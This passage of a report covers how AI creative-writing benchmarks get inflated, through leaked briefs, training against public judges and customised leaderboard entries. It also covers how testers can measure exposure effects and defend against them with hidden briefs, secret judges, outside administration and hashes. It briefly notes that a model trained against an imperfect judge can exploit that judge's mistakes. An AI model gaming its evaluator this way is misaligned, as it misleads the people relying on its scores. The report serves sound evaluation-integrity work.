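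*Rewarding Creativity* (Li, Lei and colleagues at Alibaba, 2026) describes a judge that explains its verdicts and agrees with human judgements 68% of the time, where guessing would score 50%. The team used it to train a story model, which they report beat Gemini 2.5 Pro on overall quality. A judge that is wrong about a third of the time can still improve a model, but it makes many mistakes that the model can exploit.

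### Launch claims and proof

Companies cite creative-writing scores when they advertise new models. *Grok 4.1* (2025), xAI's launch announcement for that model, reported its result on EQ-Bench's Creative Writing v3. According to TestingCatalog, the score was 1722, about 600 points above xAI's previous best. VentureBeat reported that this put Grok 4.1 second on the benchmark.

xAI had the opportunity to train to this test, because the briefs and the judge are public. It also says it used advanced reasoning models to reward the new model during training, with style and personality among the targets. But it doesn't say that it used the benchmark's briefs or a copy of its judge, and a high score is no proof that it did. Grok 4.1 may simply write better. In blind comparisons on xAI's own services, it beat the previous model 64.78% of the time, although those comparisons covered requests of every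 kind and xAI ran them itself.

Llama 4 is a clearer case. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), Arena's operators called Meta's entry "a customized model to optimize for human preference" and said that Meta should have made this clearer. The operators then added the publicly downloadable version as a separate entry. The next table lists what the evidence shows and what it leaves open in each case.

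| Case | Proven | Not proven |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's Llama 4 entry on Arena | Meta customised it to win human preference | How much of its score came from choosing among 27 variants |
| The small model by Rajendhran and colleagues | They trained it against the judge that later ranked it third | How much of its gain a larger group of readers would see |
| Google and OpenAI on Arena | They received an estimated 19.2% and 20.4% of the data | That they trained on this data |
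| Grok 4.1 on Creative Writing v3 | xAI rewarded it with AI judges and advertised the score | That xAI trained it for this benchmark |

Proof that a developer trained to the test usually has to come from the developer's own disclosure, from training data that outsiders can search, or from an experiment. Opportunity alone is not enough evidence, because every developer with an internet connection has it.

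### Measuring the effect of exposure

Finding a test item in a model's training data doesn't show how much that item raised the score. *LeakScale* (Divyansh Singh, 2026) measured this effect in an experiment with 2,048 new tasks in Python and the database language SQL. Each task offered four possible values, and only a private list showed which one was correct. A model that hadn't seen the list could only guess, so its accuracy should have been about 25%.

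Singh divided the tasks into two halves, A and B. He trained one copy of a model on the answers to half A and another copy on the answers to half B, then gave both copies every task. Each task therefore had one copy that had seen its answer and one that hadn't. The effect of exposure is the average difference between them:

effect = (1/F) × Σ (accuracy of the exposed copy − accuracy of the unexposed copy)

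where F is the number of tasks and the sum runs over all of them. Because both copies attempt the same tasks, a difference in difficulty can't explain the result. Both copies also had equal amounts of training, so the effect isn't just a benefit of extra practice.

Singh tested this with two models, Mistral 7B and Gemma 4 31B. Exposure raised accuracy by 3.22 to 10.66 percentage points, depending on the model and the programming language. The gains were still 3.21 to 10.31 points when he reworded the tasks, and 2.80 to 5.60 points when he kept the structure but renamed tables, columns or fields. Rewriting a leaked test therefore doesn't make it clean, which agrees with the evidence on soft contamination.

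These figures don't carry over to fiction. They don't measure ordinary leaks in programming tests either, because Singh deliberately showed the models each answer many times in a final stage of training. But the same design would work for stories. A tester could write 120 briefs, commission several stories for each, and fine-tune one copy of an open model on the stories for half the briefs and another copy on the rest. Both copies would then write a new story for every brief. If readers who didn't know which copy wrote which story preferred the one from the copy trained on that brief 56% of the time, exposure would add about six percentage points to a model's win rate against an equal model.

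Such an experiment shows how much a leak can raise a score. It can't show whether a particular company trained on the briefs, and nobody outside the company can run it on a closed model.

### Comparing published and hidden briefs

A tester can look for signs of training to the test in a closed model by giving it two sets of briefs, one published before its training and one hidden. The tester should draw both sets at random from a single pool. Otherwise the model may do worse on the hidden briefs only because they are harder.

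Suppose each set has 60 briefs with 15 readers per brief, and the model's win rate against human writers is 54% on the published briefs and 47% on the hidden ones. The interval for the difference is

(p₁ − p₂) ± 1.96 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂)

With the design effect of 3.1, n₁ and n₂ are each about 290. The difference is seven points, with a 95% interval from −1 to 15. The published briefs may have given the model a large advantage or none, so this result wouldn't justify an accusation.

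The test was too small from the start. If the true gap is seven points, a test of this size will detect it only about 39% of the time. Testers usually aim for 80%, which is called the power of the test. The number of briefs needed in each set is

(3.1 / 15) × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₁ − p₂)²

which comes to about 165. As in the earlier example, extra readers help little. Even an unlimited number of them wouldn't bring the requirement below about 120 briefs.

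A random split makes the two sets equally difficult on average, but one can still turn out harder by chance, which the interval allows for. The tester can also run an older model whose training ended before the first set came out. If that model also does seven points better on the published briefs, those briefs are probably either easier for AI systems or paired with weaker human stories.

Even if there is no gap between the two sets, the developer may still have trained to the test. A model trained to score well with the test's judge, or to handle ten-element briefs in general, will improve on both sets. Human readers, or briefs in another form such as the editor's letters, are more likely to reveal that kind of training.

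### Defences and their costs

| Defence | What it mainly prevents | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden briefs | Training on the briefs, or choosing a version with them | Outsiders can't inspect the test beforehand |
| New briefs after each use | Training on briefs that leaked during the last test | New human stories every round |
| Judges unknown to developers | Training against the same judge | Validating each new judge |
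| Outside administration | Flattering settings and specially prepared versions | Fees, and trust in the administrator |
| A limit on entries | Reporting the luckiest of many results | Less feedback for honest developers |

A closed model usually runs on its developer's servers, so the developer can see the hidden briefs once the test begins. The tester can use an ordinary customer account and mix the briefs with other requests, but should assume that the developer could still find them in its records. The briefs are safer with open models, which the tester can run on a private computer.

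A test set that has been used therefore needs replacing before the next model arrives. Hou, Jiao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Zero Gap Is Not Restoration* that rebuilding a benchmark is expensive and that the new items can leak as soon as they are released. The style-emulation study paid $75 per excerpt. At that rate, 60 new human texts would cost $4,500 and 165 would cost about $12,400, not including readers' pay. Complete short stories would cost more.

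A tester can keep an automatic judge secret by using a different model and a new prompt each round and revealing them afterwards. This is easy at first, but each new judge has to be compared with experts, and its scores may not be comparable with those from earlier rounds. Secrecy also offers little protection if most judges overrate the same showy prose, because a developer can train against several of them and expect the gains to carry over to the secret one. Newly recruited human readers are harder to train for, although a developer can hire similar readers and learn their tastes. Doing so is harmless if it makes the model's stories more enjoyable to people in general.

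With outside administration, someone other than the developer chooses the settings, collects the stories and reports the result. xAI published its Creative Writing v3 result while still working with the benchmark's author to get it onto the leaderboard. An administrator can also check that the tested model is the one customers get, for example by buying ordinary access after the launch and repeating part of the test. An administrator that depends on AI companies for fees or early access to models may hesitate to publish an embarrassing result, so it helps if the companies pay in advance and have no right to stop publication.

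A limit of three entries would cut the average inflation in the earlier example from 20 points to 8. The limit has to cover a whole test round, because a company allowed three entries at a time could test three new ones every week. Companies could also get around it by entering models through partners or under other names. A stricter rule is to have each developer name one final version in advance and score only that version, using briefs and readers that played no part in choosing it. Developers lose useful feedback under this rule, and some may refuse to take part. They can still compare as many versions as they like in-house, using their own briefs, but a version that does well there by luck won't carry that luck over to the official result.

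### Can anyone check a secret test?

A serious drawback of keeping the briefs secret is that outsiders can't check whether the tester chose ones that suit a favourite model, compared that model with weak human stories or left out an awkward result. Readers of the report have to take the tester's word, which a public benchmark is supposed to make unnecessary.

The best approach is to publish each test set after use, along with every story, every reader's choice and the full log. Outsiders can then recount the votes, search the stories for copied text, have new readers judge the same pairs, and check whether the human stories were any good.

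A tester who publishes the briefs after the test can prove that they were fixed in advance by also putting a hash of the complete set in the preregistered plan. A hash is a short code that software calculates from a file, and changing a single comma produces a different code. Once the tester releases the file, anyone can recalculate the hash and check that it matches the one in the plan. A hash can't show whether somebody leaked the briefs to a developer before the test, so the tester should also record who had access to them.

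By the time the briefs are published, the company may have withdrawn the model and a later model may have trained on them, so nobody can repeat the original test exactly. Developers can also learn what readers liked from the published stories and votes. Testers have to accept this, because a result that nobody can ever inspect deserves little trust.

Retired briefs can help a tester check whether developers are training to the test. The tester could write 330 briefs at the start, commission a human story for each, and randomly choose 165 briefs for the first year. After that test, the tester would publish those 165 and keep the rest hidden. A model trained the following year could then write stories for both sets, which would provide enough briefs to detect a seven-point gap between its results on the two. At $75 each, the human stories would cost about $25,000, and the tester would have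 to keep 165 briefs secret for at least a year.
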